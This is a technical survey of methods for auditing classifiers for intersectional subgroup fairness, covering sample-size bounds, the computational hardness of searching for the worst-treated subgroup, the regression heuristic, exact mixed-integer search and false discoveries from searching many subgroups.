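Each probability here is a share of the whole population, so every person in the sample contributes to the estimate, whether or not they belong to the subgroup.

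An auditor can reasonably treat the overall acceptance rate b as known, because a large sample estimates it closely. Each member of the subgroup scores 1 − b if the classifier accepts them and −b if it rejects them, and everyone else scores zero. The weighted violation is the absolute value of the average score over everyone. Since the scores span a range of 1, Hoeffding's inequality applies as before, but n is now the size of the whole sample. With about 73,000 people, an auditor can estimate the weighted violations of all 59,048 conjunctions to within 0.01. Estimating the unweighted rates that closely would take about 75 million.

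The two errors mean different things, however. An error of 0.01 in the weighted violation is an error of 2 points in the gap for a group that makes up half the population, and 10 points for a group that makes up a tenth. For a group that makes up one in 1,024 people, it is an error of more than 1,000 points, so the estimate gives no information about the gap. The sample of 73,000 would include only about 72 people from that group. The weighting reduces the amount of data needed because it allows much larger errors in the gaps for small groups.

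Kearns and colleagues remark that with d yes/no attributes, an auditor can estimate 2ᵈ averages to within ε from a sample on the order of d/ε² people. This holds for averages over the whole sample, like those in the formula above. To estimate rates within subgroups to the same accuracy, the auditor needs on the order of d/ε² people in each subgroup.

The choice of subgroup family matters more than it did for unweighted rates, because the rarity of subgroups is no longer the main factor in how much data is needed. The table shows the sample size needed to estimate every weighted violation to within 0.01, again with δ = 0.05.

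| Yes/no attributes | All conjunctions | All unions of full combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73,000 | 3.6 million |
| 20 | 128,000 | 3.6 billion |

The number of conjunctions grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so its logarithm grows only linearly. The number of unions is 2 raised to the number of full combinations. That exponent doubles with each added attribute, so even the logarithm of the number of unions grows exponentially. An auditor can therefore add attributes to a family of conjunctions without needing an impractical amount of data, but even a national census would be too small to audit every union of full combinations of 20 attributes.

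### Infinite families

A family such as "everyone under a given age" has infinitely many members, so the formula with M does not apply. The data needed depends instead on how many different subsets of the sample the family can pick out. By Sauer's lemma, the logarithm of that number grows only as d × ln n for a family of VC dimension d.

Kearns and colleagues use this fact to prove a uniform convergence theorem, meaning that one sample gives good estimates for every member of a family at the same time. Let the classifier come from a family H of VC dimension d_H and let the subgroups have VC dimension d_G. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted violation in a sample of m people is close to the one in the population for every classifier in H and every subgroup in G. The error is at most of the order of

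√(((d_H + d_G) × ln m + ln(1/δ)) / m)

apart from further logarithmic factors. The sample size therefore has to grow roughly as (d_H + d_G)/ε².

The two dimensions add because the proof combines each classifier and subgroup into a single rule, "is in the subgroup and gets a positive decision". The number of subsets these combined rules can pick out is at most the number for the classifiers times the number for the subgroups. Sauer's lemma limits each number to a power of m, and multiplying powers of m adds their exponents.

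The classifier's family affects how much data is needed when a developer trains and audits on the same records, because training may have selected a classifier that looks fair on those records by luck. An outside auditor who tests a finished classifier on a fresh sample has only one classifier to consider, so the sample size needed doesn't depend on d_H.

In the crime data, which covered 1,994 communities, Kearns and colleagues trained linear threshold classifiers on 122 features, so d_H = 123. Their subgroups had a VC dimension of 19. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the possible error in the measured violation is √(142/1,994), or about 0.27, ten times the violation of 0.026 they found before imposing a fairness constraint. By the same rough calculation, reducing the possible error to 0.01 would take 1.4 million records. Worst-case bounds often overstate the real error, but we cannot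 conclude from this one that the violation would reappear in other communities. Kearns and colleagues set the problem aside by treating the 1,994 records as the whole population.

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, prove a similar theorem for unweighted error rates. How far off the estimate for a subgroup can be depends on how many of its own members are in the sample. The richness of the families matters only through their dimensions or, if they are finite, through the logarithm of their sizes. So infinite families follow the same pattern as the 59,048 conjunctions.

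They also show that learning need not take much more data than measuring. A sample on the order of ln(|G| × |H|/δ) / (ε² × s), where s is again the smallest share, is enough to train a predictor that does almost as well on every subgroup as the best rule in H for that subgroup alone. Calibration takes more data because it divides each subgroup further by predicted probability.

General theorems like these show how the amount of data needed grows, but they are poor guides to planning an audit. With Tosh and Hsu's published constants, each of the 59,048 conjunctions would need around 900,000 people, compared with 2,935 under the simple formula.

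### What the weighting gives up

At level γ, a subgroup that makes up less than γ of the population has no protection, and the real cut-off is often higher. If a classifier accepts half the population, no group's acceptance rate can differ from the overall rate by more than 50 points. With γ = 0.01, a group smaller than 2% of the population then passes the audit even if the classifier rejects all its members. Lowering γ protects smaller groups but requires more data. To distinguish a violation of 0.01 from none across the 59,048 conjunctions, an auditor would want errors below 0.005, which takes about 290,000 people.

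Himmelreich and colleagues are therefore right that this sets a lower standard for minorities, and Molina and Loiseau (2022) make the same objection in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*. Kearns and colleagues defend the approach as a statistical necessity because no auditor can estimate a rate for a group that hardly appears in the data. But that only shows that the auditor does not know how the classifier treats a small group, and passing the classifier takes this lack of knowledge as evidence that the group is treated fairly.

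The other complaint, that weighting discourages data collection, depends on how the auditor measures a group's share. In the earlier example, the violation rose from 0.007 to 0.14 because extra records raised a group with 15% accuracy from 1% of the data to 20%. (Himmelreich and colleagues' paper prints 0.014, which would be right for a share of 2%, not 20%.)

Kearns and colleagues define a group's share over the population, so collecting more records about the group does not change its share. If a sample of 10,000 people includes 100 members of the group, matching its 1% share of the population, and the developer adds 2,375 more members, the group becomes 20% of the sample. The auditor can correct for the oversampling by counting each member as 0.05 of a person (0.01/0.20) and everyone else as 1.24 people (0.99/0.80). The weighted violation stays near 0.007, but the estimate of the group's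 accuracy now uses 2,475 people instead of 100.

Himmelreich and colleagues' experiments fit this reply. They trained classifiers on growing portions of public data sets and reported four data sets in detail, focusing on groups that made up no more than a tenth of the data. When they added only members of a small group, that group's violation rose in every case in two of the data sets and, at least at first, in nearly every case in the other two. When they enlarged the whole data set and kept the groups' shares the same, the violations held steady in one data set and tended to fall in the other three. The disincentive therefore exists when an auditor takes the shares directly from an unbalanced sample, but not when the shares are correct.

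Getting them right requires outside information about the people on whom the classifier will be used. A census can give the share of Black women over 60 among residents, but not among loan applicants. For false positive rates, the auditor also needs to know what share of the population is both in the group and truly negative. The reply also leaves the complaint about minorities unanswered. Extra records make the auditor surer that the classifier is failing the group with 15% accuracy, but the group's violation is still 0.007, so it passes at γ = 0.01.

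### Testing the worst gap without weighting

An auditor who wants one standard for every group could drop the weighting and look for the largest gap. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) consider a population divided into |G| groups of equal size, such as all combinations of several attributes. They prove that any test that reliably distinguishes a classifier with no gaps from one whose largest gap is at least ε needs a random sample of the order of |G|/ε². The sample must be this large because the whole disparity may fall on a single group, which contains only one person in |G|. Each additional yes/no attribute doubles the number of groups and therefore the required sample.

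The paper also gives a limit for a sample of 50,000. With more than about 200,000 groups, no test for a gap of 10 points can be reliable, even if "reliable" means being wrong up to 45% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Eighteen yes/no attributes are enough to exceed that limit, since they produce 262,144 groups.

Their alternative adapts conditional value-at-risk, a measure used in finance for the average loss in the worst cases. The auditor ranks the groups by the size of their gaps, takes the worst-treated ones until they make up a chosen share t of the population, and averages their gaps, weighted by group size. If t = 1, the result is the average gap over the whole population. If the groups are equal in size and t is a single group's share, the result is the largest gap. For values of t in between, the auditor gives up some protection in return for a smaller sample.

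This measure can catch a disparity that an audit of weighted conjunctions misses, such as the one from the classifier that accepts only people with an even number of yeses. Every full combination has a gap of 50 points, so the average over the worst tenth is also 50 points. The auditor need not find a rule that describes the rejected people.

The test compares pairs of people from the same group. If every group has the same acceptance rate, two people from the same group receive the same decision no more often than two people from different groups. If the rates differ, members of the same group agree more often. The auditor can use these pairs to estimate how much the rates vary across groups without knowing any one group's rate, and reports a violation if the estimated variance is at least tε²/2. Pairs from the same group start to appear once the sample reaches about √|G| people, for the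 same reason that 23 people in a room are likely to include two with the same birthday.

For fixed t and ε, the required sample therefore grows roughly as √|G| instead of |G| when there are very many groups. The full guarantee is less impressive, because its upper limit on the sample size has a second term:

√|G| / (ε²t) + |G|^(1/3) / (ε⁴t²)

If ε and t are both 0.1, then ignoring constants, the second term keeps this limit above |G|/ε² until there are about a million groups. An auditor who can find two members of any group on request can instead pick groups at random and examine two people from each. Provided that no group is too large, the sample size is then on the order of 1/(ε⁴t²), or a million with the same values, regardless of the number of groups.

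The test needed much less data in simulations, though the disparity in them was large and widespread. Monteiro Paes and colleagues created 1,024 groups and gave a random fifth of them an acceptance rate of 5% and the rest a rate of 50%. When the groups were equal in size, examining pairs from randomly chosen groups almost always gave the right answer with 100 people, while a direct search for the largest gap still performed poorly with 1,500.

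A single mistreated group is much harder to detect. If one of 1,024 equal groups has a gap of 50 points and the rest have almost none, the average over the worst tenth is only about half a point. With population shares as the weights, a group's contribution to the measure is its weighted violation divided by t, so gaps in small groups again count for less. The auditor can give small groups larger weights, but one group among a thousand will still count for little unless its weight is far above the others'. The paper acknowledges that its test could overlook gaps in rare groups that the sample misses. A positive result is more informative because the average over the worst groups cannot exceed the largest gap. If that average is at least ε, some group has a gap of at least ε, though the test does not identify which one.

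### Estimating combinations from single attributes

Molina and Loiseau try to infer how a classifier treats small combinations of groups, such as Black women, from how it treats the larger groups. They compare groups by the ratio of their rates. Suppose a classifier accepts 40% of people overall, 36% of women and 30% of Black people. Women's rate is 0.9 times the overall rate and Black people's is 0.75 times, so a natural guess for Black women is 40% × 0.9 × 0.75 = 27%.

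Molina and Loiseau prove that multiplying ratios in this way is exact if the protected attributes are independent of one another, both in the population and among the people who receive each decision. These conditions can't both hold in this example. The classifier rejects 60% of people overall, 64% of women and 70% of Black people, so the same calculation gives a rejection rate of 74.7% for Black women. Added to their calculated acceptance rate of 27%, that makes 101.7%. For a yes/no classifier, both conditions can hold exactly only if at most one attribute has any disparity. The proof also covers classifiers with more than two possible answers, but Molina and Loiseau say that the conditions are too strong to expect in practice.

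The method can still be useful as an approximation. In tests on 12 data sets, each with eight protected attributes, drawn from 2.5 million records of the 1990 US census, its estimates of the worst ratio between any two combinations were reasonably close to the true value on average. They also stabilized with much less data than direct estimates did, because they need enough people with each attribute, not with each combination. But for the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, the method wrongly predicts no disparity at all, because all the single-attribute ratios are 1.

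Molina and Loiseau therefore add a margin for dependence between the attributes. They measure the dependence with a number s*, which is zero when both conditions hold and which an auditor can estimate from the whole sample. They prove that the ratio exceeds the prediction plus the margin in at most a share δ of random comparisons. The margin is 2√2 × s*/√δ on a logarithmic scale, so with δ = 0.1, as in their experiments, even s* = 0.1 multiplies the permitted ratio by about 2.4. They call the bounds "not very effective".

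The random comparisons are a further weakness, because each one takes two people who received the same decision and compares the rates at which their groups receive it. Suppose a classifier accepts 99% of Black men and white women but only 1% of Black women and white men. Two randomly chosen accepted people both come from the favoured groups 98% of the time, and those groups have equal rates. Two rejected people both come from the other groups equally often, and those groups also have equal rates. At δ = 0.1, the classifier therefore counts as perfectly fair even though it rejects 99% of Black women.

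The method works better when combined with direct measurement wherever there is enough data. Molina and Loiseau's procedure starts with each attribute on its own and repeatedly merges two sets of attributes, such as race and sex, choosing the merger that leaves the least dependence between the sets. It allows a merger only if the sample has enough people in every combination within the merged set. The auditor measures rates directly within each set and multiplies ratios only across sets. This improved the estimates in the census tests. As the sample grows, more attributes can merge, until the auditor is measuring every combination of all the attributes directly.

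## Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

With enough data, an auditor can estimate the weighted violation of every subgroup in a family, but still has to find the largest violation. The obvious method is to compute each subgroup's violation in turn. Kearns and colleagues point out that this enumeration takes time proportional to the number of subgroups, because each one requires only a single average.

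### When enumeration becomes impossible

A computer that checks a million subgroups a second can search all 59,048 conjunctions of ten yes/no attributes in less than a tenth of a second. With 20 attributes there are 3.5 billion conjunctions, which take about an hour, and with 30 attributes the search takes six and a half years. The amount of data needed grows far more slowly, so an auditor can have enough data for a search that would take too long to run.

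The numbers grow even faster when attributes have more than two values. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, counted the conjunctions in ten data sets from a 2018 US census survey. A data set with four protected attributes had 1,229, and those with 14 had 5.8 billion. One data set with 14 attributes, comparing residents of Hawaii and Maine, contains 13,837 records, so it has more than 400,000 subgroups per record.

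Weighting by size lets the auditor skip small groups. If the classifier accepts half the population and γ = 0.01, any group below 2% of the population passes, and so does every narrower group inside it. When 20 independent attributes each split the population in half, six conditions leave 1.6% of people, so the auditor can stop at five. That reduces the search from 3.5 billion conjunctions to about 584,000.

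The shortcut fails when most people have the same value on most attributes. Suppose there are 40 independent attributes and 95% of people have the common value of each. Then 13% of people have the common value of all 40. Every conjunction of common values covers at least that many people, and there are about 1.1 trillion such conjunctions.

Linear threshold rules are even harder to enumerate, because an auditor has to try different weights. With 20 possible weights per attribute, there are 400 rules for two attributes and about 2.6 × 10²³ for 18.

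### Turning the search into a prediction problem

Kearns and colleagues avoid listing the subgroups by treating the search as a machine learning problem. If a classifier treats a subgroup differently, knowing whether someone belongs to it helps predict the classifier's decision about them. Conversely, if a rule based on protected attributes predicts the decisions better than chance, the people it picks out have an unusual acceptance rate.

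For example, suppose a classifier accepts half of 1,000 people, and accepts 80% of a subgroup that makes up 20% of them:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 340 | 460 | 800 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The subgroup's weighted violation is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. Predicting "accepted" for members and "rejected" for everyone else gives the right decision for 160 members and 460 other people. That is an accuracy of 62%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

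Hsu and colleagues prove an exact formula for this connection. Let b be the overall acceptance rate, α the subgroup's share of the population and r the subgroup's acceptance rate. Then

accuracy = b × α + (1 − b) × (1 − α) + 2 × α × (r − b)

The first two terms give the accuracy the guess would have if membership and decisions were unrelated. When b = 1/2, they sum to 1/2 for a group of any size, and the last term is twice the weighted violation. In the example, this gives 0.50 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.62. If the classifier accepted only 20% of the subgroup, the accuracy would be 38%, and reversing the guess would raise it to 62% again.

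Accuracy is a poor guide when the classifier accepts far more or far fewer than half of people. Suppose it accepts 10% of people overall and 25% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the population. The weighted violation is 0.03, and guessing that the classifier accepts members and rejects everyone else is right 80% of the time. But guessing that it rejects everyone is right 90% of the time, so a search that maximized accuracy would choose that guess and miss the subgroup.

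The solution is to use the scores from which an auditor can estimate the weighted violation. Each accepted member of the subgroup scores 1 − b, each rejected member scores −b, and everyone outside the subgroup scores zero. In a population of 1,000, the subgroup in the last example has 50 accepted members, who score 0.9 each, and 150 rejected members, who score −0.1 each. The total is 30, or 0.03 per person in the population. Guessing that the classifier rejects everybody corresponds to an empty subgroup, whose total is zero. The auditor therefore needs the rule whose members have the highest total score, or the lowest to find a group with too few acceptances. Finding such a rule is called cost-sensitive classification, and many learning programs can attempt it.

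To search for unequal false positive rates, the auditor keeps only the people who are truly negative and looks for unequal rates of positive decisions among them. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* gives the false positive violation as the statistical parity violation among truly negative people multiplied by their share of the population. In the crime data, 70% of communities are truly negative, so the false positive violation of 0.026 that Kearns and colleagues found is equivalent to a statistical parity violation of about 0.037 among those communities. The same approach works for other measures. Hsu and colleagues note that an auditor can search for a subgroup with unusually low accuracy by replacing the decision with whether the classifier was right.

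### Auditing and learning are equally hard

In agnostic learning, an algorithm looks for a rule that is nearly the best in a family, without assuming that any rule fits perfectly. In weak agnostic learning, if some rule in the family beats a coin toss by a given margin, the algorithm only has to find a rule that beats it by a smaller margin. Kearns and colleagues prove that weak agnostic learning is equivalent to auditing when the classifier accepts half the population and the family contains the opposite of each of its rules.

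An auditor can use a learning algorithm by giving it the classifier's decisions as the labels to predict. If some subgroup has a weighted violation of γ, its membership rule predicts the decisions with accuracy at least 1/2 + γ. A learning algorithm that comes within ε of this returns a rule with accuracy at least 1/2 + γ − ε. The proof then shows that this rule or its opposite picks out a subgroup with a violation of at least (γ − ε)/2.

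An auditing algorithm can be used for learning on any data set in which half the labels are positive, by treating the labels as a classifier's decisions. If some rule predicts the labels with an accuracy of 1/2 + γ, there is a subgroup with a violation of at least γ/2. An auditing algorithm with an error of at most ε then finds a subgroup with a violation of at least γ/2 − ε, and membership in it predicts the labels with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ/2 − ε.

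These guarantees get weaker at each step. A subgroup with a violation of 0.06 guarantees an accuracy of only 56%, and a rule with that accuracy guarantees a violation of only 0.03. The exact formula avoids this loss because a violation of 0.06 always means 62% accuracy, and vice versa.

Because of the equivalence, hardness results about learning also apply to auditing. Kearns and colleagues show that, under standard but unproved assumptions in complexity theory, there are populations for which no polynomial-time algorithm can audit conjunctions or linear threshold rules. Such an algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The result covers both statistical parity and false positive rates.

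No auditing program for these families can therefore be both fast and reliable on every possible data set, but a particular data set may still be easy to audit. The theorem concerns how running time grows in the worst case, and enumeration still handles ten yes/no attributes in a fraction of a second. The equivalence also holds for each population separately, so a learning method that works well on one lender's records can audit that lender even if it would fail elsewhere. Kearns and colleagues are encouraged that methods such as logistic regression and neural networks often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case.

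To declare a classifier fair, an auditor has to know that no better rule exists. That record of success at ordinary prediction tasks gives no evidence of this, because a model that predicts disease with 95% accuracy is useful even if a better one exists.

Hsu and colleagues show that auditing subgroups defined by linear threshold rules can be hard even when every attribute follows a bell curve. Their proof uses a classifier that adds up each person's attributes using secret weights, adds a little noise, divides the range of totals into thin stripes, and accepts people in every other stripe. Anyone who knows the weights can find a subgroup with too many acceptances by placing a cut-off at the right point, but to everyone else the decisions look like coin tosses, which would be perfectly fair. If a problem on which some modern encryption relies is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time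 algorithm can distinguish this classifier from coin tosses, so none can reliably determine even whether a mistreated subgroup exists.

In principle, a developer could use this construction to hide a disparity. But the hidden violation is about as large as the width of a stripe, which must shrink as the number of attributes grows. The proof therefore does not rule out an efficient audit for violations above a fixed size.

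### The regression heuristic

In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues searched for subgroups with linear regression, which is fast but does not always find the worst one. To look for a high false positive rate, the procedure is:

1. Keep only the truly negative people and calculate the false positive rate among them.
2. Give each person a score of 1 minus that rate if the classifier labelled them positive, and 0 minus that rate if it did not.
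3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the scores from the protected attributes.
4. Form a subgroup from everyone whose predicted score is above zero, and calculate its actual weighted violation.

Reversing the signs of the scores turns this into a search for a subgroup with a low rate. Since the prediction is a weighted sum of attributes, a linear threshold rule always defines the resulting subgroup. But the regression weights minimise squared error, so they do not always produce the subgroup with the highest total score.

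The guarantee is therefore one-sided. If the procedure finds a subgroup with a violation of 0.02, anyone can confirm it by counting, and the largest violation in the sample is at least 0.02. The violation it found may still be due to chance and not recur in new people. If the procedure finds nothing, a much larger violation may still exist.

The heuristic can fail badly on the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. Neither race nor sex alone predicts the decisions, so a regression on those two attributes gives both a weight of zero and predicts the same score for everybody. In a random sample the weights will differ slightly from zero, and the heuristic will usually return a group such as all women, whose violation is close to zero. It therefore misses the kind of problem that subgroup auditing was designed to catch, even though a linear threshold rule can pick out Black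 women exactly, with a weighted violation of 0.125. Adding a third attribute that marks Black women would fix this case, because the regression would then predict every decision perfectly and the heuristic would return the half of the population that the classifier accepts, with a violation of 0.25.

The heuristic misses subgroups in real data too. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* compared it with a slower, more thorough search over linear threshold rules, using samples of 50,000 people from five Californian census data sets. The comparison treated the labels in the data as a classifier's decisions. The slower search consistently found subgroups with notably larger violations, so software based on the heuristic could declare a classifier fair when it was not.

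### A brute-force check

Kearns and colleagues recognised that their classifiers might look fairer than they were, because the heuristic also supplied the subgroups used in training. To check, they ran a brute-force search on the crime data alongside the training game, in which one player picks classifiers and the other picks the subgroup treated worst. They kept the search manageable by protecting only two attributes, the percentages of a community's residents who were white and Black. They varied the weight on each attribute from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and calculated the violation for each of the resulting 400 subgroups.

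In the first round, before training imposed any fairness constraint, the largest violation was 0.028, and 245 of the 400 subgroups had violations above 0.02. The classifier wrongly labelled communities as violent more often where the white share was high and the Black share low. By round 7 this pattern had reversed, and by round 13 it had switched back. The swings then became smaller, and by round 1,301 the largest violation was below 0.0028. For a subgroup containing a tenth of the population, the gap could then be at most 2.8 points, compared with 28 in the first round.

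These results show that training against an imperfect search can remove disparities that the search might have missed. However, the test covered fewer than 400 distinct subgroups. The cut-off was always zero, so only the ratio between the two weights mattered, and rules such as (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) picked out the same communities. The main experiments used 18 protected attributes, which makes the heuristic far more likely to miss a subgroup and is too many to check by brute force.

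### Auditing bell-curve data

Hsu and colleagues get around the hardness results by assuming that the protected attributes are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution. Their method relies on the exact formula for accuracy. The first two terms of that formula are constant among subgroups of the same size, so the subgroup whose membership best predicts the decisions, or their opposite, also has the largest violation.

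The auditor therefore searches one subgroup size at a time. For each size, a learning algorithm looks for the rule that best predicts the decisions and the rule that best predicts their opposite, and the auditor keeps the larger violation. If the sizes run from a to b in n equal steps, skipping the sizes in between lowers the largest violation found by at most 2(b − a)/n. For example, with 160 steps between 10% and 90% of the population, the reduction is at most 0.01, in addition to any error in the learning itself.

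This approach also avoids a problem with the original equivalence, which guarantees only rules slightly better than chance. Learning theorists usually strengthen weak rules by boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the people earlier rules misclassified. But reweighting changes the distribution of the data, so an algorithm that depends on the data following a bell curve may stop working.

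The method needs a learning algorithm with a small error for each subgroup size. For bell-curve data, Hsu and colleagues had such an algorithm only for rules that split the population in half. They can then find, with high probability, a half of the population whose gap is within 2ε of the largest possible. For a fixed ε, the data and running time needed grow as a power of the number of attributes, and the exponent increases as ε shrinks. With 18 attributes, even an exponent of 10 would mean about 3.6 trillion records.

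In return, the audit can certify that no such subgroup has a large gap, which the regression heuristic cannot do. Auditors need not take the bell-curve assumption on trust, because other researchers have developed tests for the properties of the data that such algorithms rely on. But yes/no attributes such as sex cannot follow a bell curve. For now, the audit matters mainly as a proof that efficient auditing with a guarantee is possible for some infinite family of subgroups. Hsu and colleagues suggest studying conjunctions next, because they are more natural in an audit and may be easier to handle.

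### Exact search for the maximum subgroup discrepancy

Němeček and colleagues make no assumption about the distribution. They accept that the search could take exponentially long in the worst case and rely on optimisation software that is usually much faster. They search for the maximum subgroup discrepancy between two sets of people, which is the largest difference, over all subgroups defined by conjunctions, between a subgroup's share of one set and its share of the other.

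To audit a classifier, the auditor compares the people it accepts with those it rejects. In the example with 1,000 people, the subgroup makes up 160 of the 500 people accepted (32%) and 40 of the 500 rejected (8%), so its discrepancy is 0.24. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that

discrepancy = weighted violation / (b × (1 − b))

where b is again the overall acceptance rate. Here that gives 0.06/0.25 = 0.24. The denominator is the same for every subgroup, so both measures identify the same subgroup as the worst treated. Only the pass mark changes. A limit of γ = 0.01 corresponds to a discrepancy of 0.04 if the classifier accepts half of all people, and 0.11 if it accepts a tenth.

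The search uses mixed-integer optimisation, a method for problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each possible condition, such as "female" or "over 60", has an unknown that equals 1 if the conjunction includes it and 0 if not. Constraints make someone a member of the subgroup exactly when they meet every chosen condition. The solver then looks for the conjunction with the largest discrepancy. It can calculate an upper limit on the discrepancy for a whole set of conjunctions that share certain conditions, and if that limit is below the best discrepancy found so far, it discards the set without examining each conjunction.

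Němeček and colleagues tested the method on their ten census data sets, with five sample sizes per data set and five random seeds per size, for a total of 250 runs. In 237 runs, the solver found the worst subgroup within ten minutes and proved that no other was worse. The other 13 runs came from three data sets with many attributes and many records. Two existing rule-learning programs, adapted to return a single conjunction, never found a larger discrepancy than the solver did, and their results were less stable.

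The tests also show that a search for the worst subgroup can reveal more than an overall measure of difference. Standard measures of the distance between two populations gave similar values, between 0.15 and 0.2, for Hawaii against Maine and for Mississippi against New Hampshire, but the maximum subgroup discrepancy was about 0.7 for one pair and 0.3 for the other.

Conjunctions are also easy to read. In a census data set on travel times, the exact search over conjunctions returned "white women", while a search over linear threshold rules returned a formula with 18 weights. However, conjunctions require the auditor to divide attributes such as age into bands, and the choice of bands can affect which subgroup the search identifies as worst treated.

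Exact search is much slower for linear threshold rules than for conjunctions because it has one yes/no unknown for each person, whereas with conjunctions the number of unknowns depends on the number of attribute values. In the tests with 50,000 people, the solver did not finish within 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours). The searches for the largest violation and the largest discrepancy should have found the same subgroup, but they found different ones because neither finished. The partial results were still useful. On the full data sets, the solver typically came within 2% of its final value in a few minutes, though on the largest it took about 1.3 hours to beat the regression heuristic.

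Even a completed search is not quite a proof. Hsu and colleagues warn that solvers get some of their speed from rounding and from complicated shortcuts that can contain errors, so they may wrongly report that no violation exists. A reported violation is safer to trust because the auditor can confirm it by counting. The open toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) can search for the subgroup with the maximum discrepancy or check a particular subgroup against a chosen tolerance.

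### Choosing a method

The methods differ in which subgroups they search, how long they take and what an auditor can conclude if they find no violation:

| Method | Subgroups searched | Running time | If it finds no violation in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Any list short enough to check | Proportional to the number of subgroups | There is none |
| Regression heuristic | Linear threshold rules | Short | There may still be a large one |
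| Bell-curve audit | Linear threshold rules covering half the population | Polynomial for a fixed error, but impractical for small errors | A large one is very unlikely, if the data fit the assumption |
| Exact search | Conjunctions | Usually under ten minutes, even for billions of subgroups | There is none, barring a solver error |
| Exact search | Linear threshold rules | Often unfinished after hours | There may still be one, unless the search finishes |

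Exact search seems the best choice for a public standard based on conjunctions once the list of subgroups is too long to enumerate. An auditor who only needs a pass or fail can save time by having the solver find any subgroup with a violation above γ, instead of the worst one. For a developer's internal search, the regression heuristic takes little compute and suggests subgroups to investigate.

Running both searches also provides a simple check on the heuristic. Every conjunction of yes/no attributes is a linear threshold rule, so the worst linear threshold subgroup must have a violation at least as large as that of the worst conjunction. If the heuristic finds a smaller violation than the exact search on the same data, it has missed the worst linear threshold subgroup.

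## Deciding whether a disparity is real

A search for the worst-treated subgroup returns one even when the classifier mistreats nobody. The auditor therefore still has to decide whether that subgroup's gap would recur among new people, and searching makes this harder.

### How a search manufactures findings

Suppose a classifier accepts each person with a 50% chance, whatever their attributes, so it satisfies statistical parity. An auditor has data on 50 people from each of the 1,024 full combinations of ten yes/no attributes. A test at the 5% level wrongly flags a fairly treated group about one time in 20, so the auditor will flag about 50 combinations. The exact number depends on how the cutoff is rounded, because the number of people accepted in each group is a whole number. Flagging every acceptance rate at least 14 percentage points from 50% gives 66 false alarms on average, and raising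 the cutoff to 16 points gives 34.

The largest of the 1,024 gaps will look alarming. Its median size is 24 points, which means the classifier accepted only 13 of the 50 people in that combination, or as many as 37. There is a 93% chance that the largest gap is at least 22 points.

Weighting gaps by group size reduces the influence of these small groups, but it doesn't prevent false alarms if the auditor can also merge them. If the auditor merges every combination with a measured acceptance rate above 50% into one group, that group has a weighted violation of about 0.028. This violation comes entirely from chance, yet it is slightly larger than the 0.026 that Kearns and colleagues found in the crime data with a much narrower family of subgroups.

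Real disparities also look larger than they are when a search finds them. A measured gap is the true gap plus sampling noise, and a search for the largest measured gap favours groups in which noise widens the gap. Suppose the classifier accepts only 30% of one combination, a true gap of 20 points. In a sample of 50 people, the measured gap is at least 24 points about a third of the time. Those measured gaps average 27 points, so an auditor who reports only gaps that large will overstate the true gap by about a third on average.

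The same noise inflates summary measures. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups exaggerate the variation because they ignore sampling error. In the fair classifier's sample, the average gap is 5.6 points and the variance of the 1,024 acceptance rates is about 0.005, although the true values are both zero. For the variance, the correction is simple:

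corrected variance = measured variance − average squared standard error

A standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate. For 50 people and a rate of 50%, it is 7.1 percentage points, or 0.071. Its square is 0.005, so the corrected variance is about zero. According to a presentation in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), developers who use an uncorrected measure may adjust a model to fix a disparity that does not exist, and make the model less accurate for everyone.

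### Scanning every subgroup

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) describes a method that scans a very large family of subgroups for one in which the outcome occurs more or less often than the model predicts. It checks predicted probabilities instead of yes/no decisions. A subgroup can include any set of values of each feature, such as "aged 20 to 29 or over 60, and living in the north or the east". Four features with five values each give about 920,000 subgroups.

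Each subgroup S gets a score that compares two explanations of the data. One is that the predictions are right, and the other is that the true odds within S are q times the predicted odds:

score(S) = max over q of [ln q × Σ yᵢ − Σ ln(1 − p̂ᵢ + q × p̂ᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened to person i and 0 if not, p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability, and the sums run over the members of S. Large groups and large errors both raise the score. The scan takes one feature at a time, finds the highest-scoring set of values for it while holding the others fixed, and stops when a full round brings no improvement. It can get stuck on a subgroup that is not the highest-scoring overall, so the version described in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) repeats the scan from random starting points.

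Zhang and Neill test whether the top-scoring subgroup's disparity could be due to chance by simulating outcomes as if the model's predictions were exactly right. They then compare the subgroup's score with the top score from each simulation.

Besides warning of overfitting, Kearns and colleagues objected that the scan creates a severe multiple-testing problem. The simulation addresses much of this objection because it compares the top-scoring subgroup from one search with the top-scoring subgroups from others. But it only shows that the predictions are wrong somewhere, not that the error is as large as measured or that the subgroup's boundaries are right.

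Zhang and Neill scanned ProPublica's records of 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. They found that the scores took too little account of prior offences, and fitted a new model that included them. In a second scan, they found that 60% of men under 25 reoffended, compared with a predicted 50%. That group had 1,101 members and was simple to describe, and the p-value, the probability of getting such a high top scan score by chance, was below 0.005.

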